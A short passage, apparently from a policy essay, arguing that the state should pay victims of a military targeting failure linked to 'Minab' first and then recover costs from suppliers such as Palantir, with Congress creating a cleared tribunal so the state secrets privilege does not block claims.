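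The state controls both, so it makes most sense for the state to pay victims first. It could then recover money from a supplier that had failed to meet a specification or hidden a known fault. The Pentagon would have a reason to write down who must check for old data, since its staff and Palantir seem to have had different understandings of who was responsible for this before Minab. Congress would have to create the scheme and let a cleared tribunal examine classified evidence. Otherwise, the state secrets privilege could stop these claims too.
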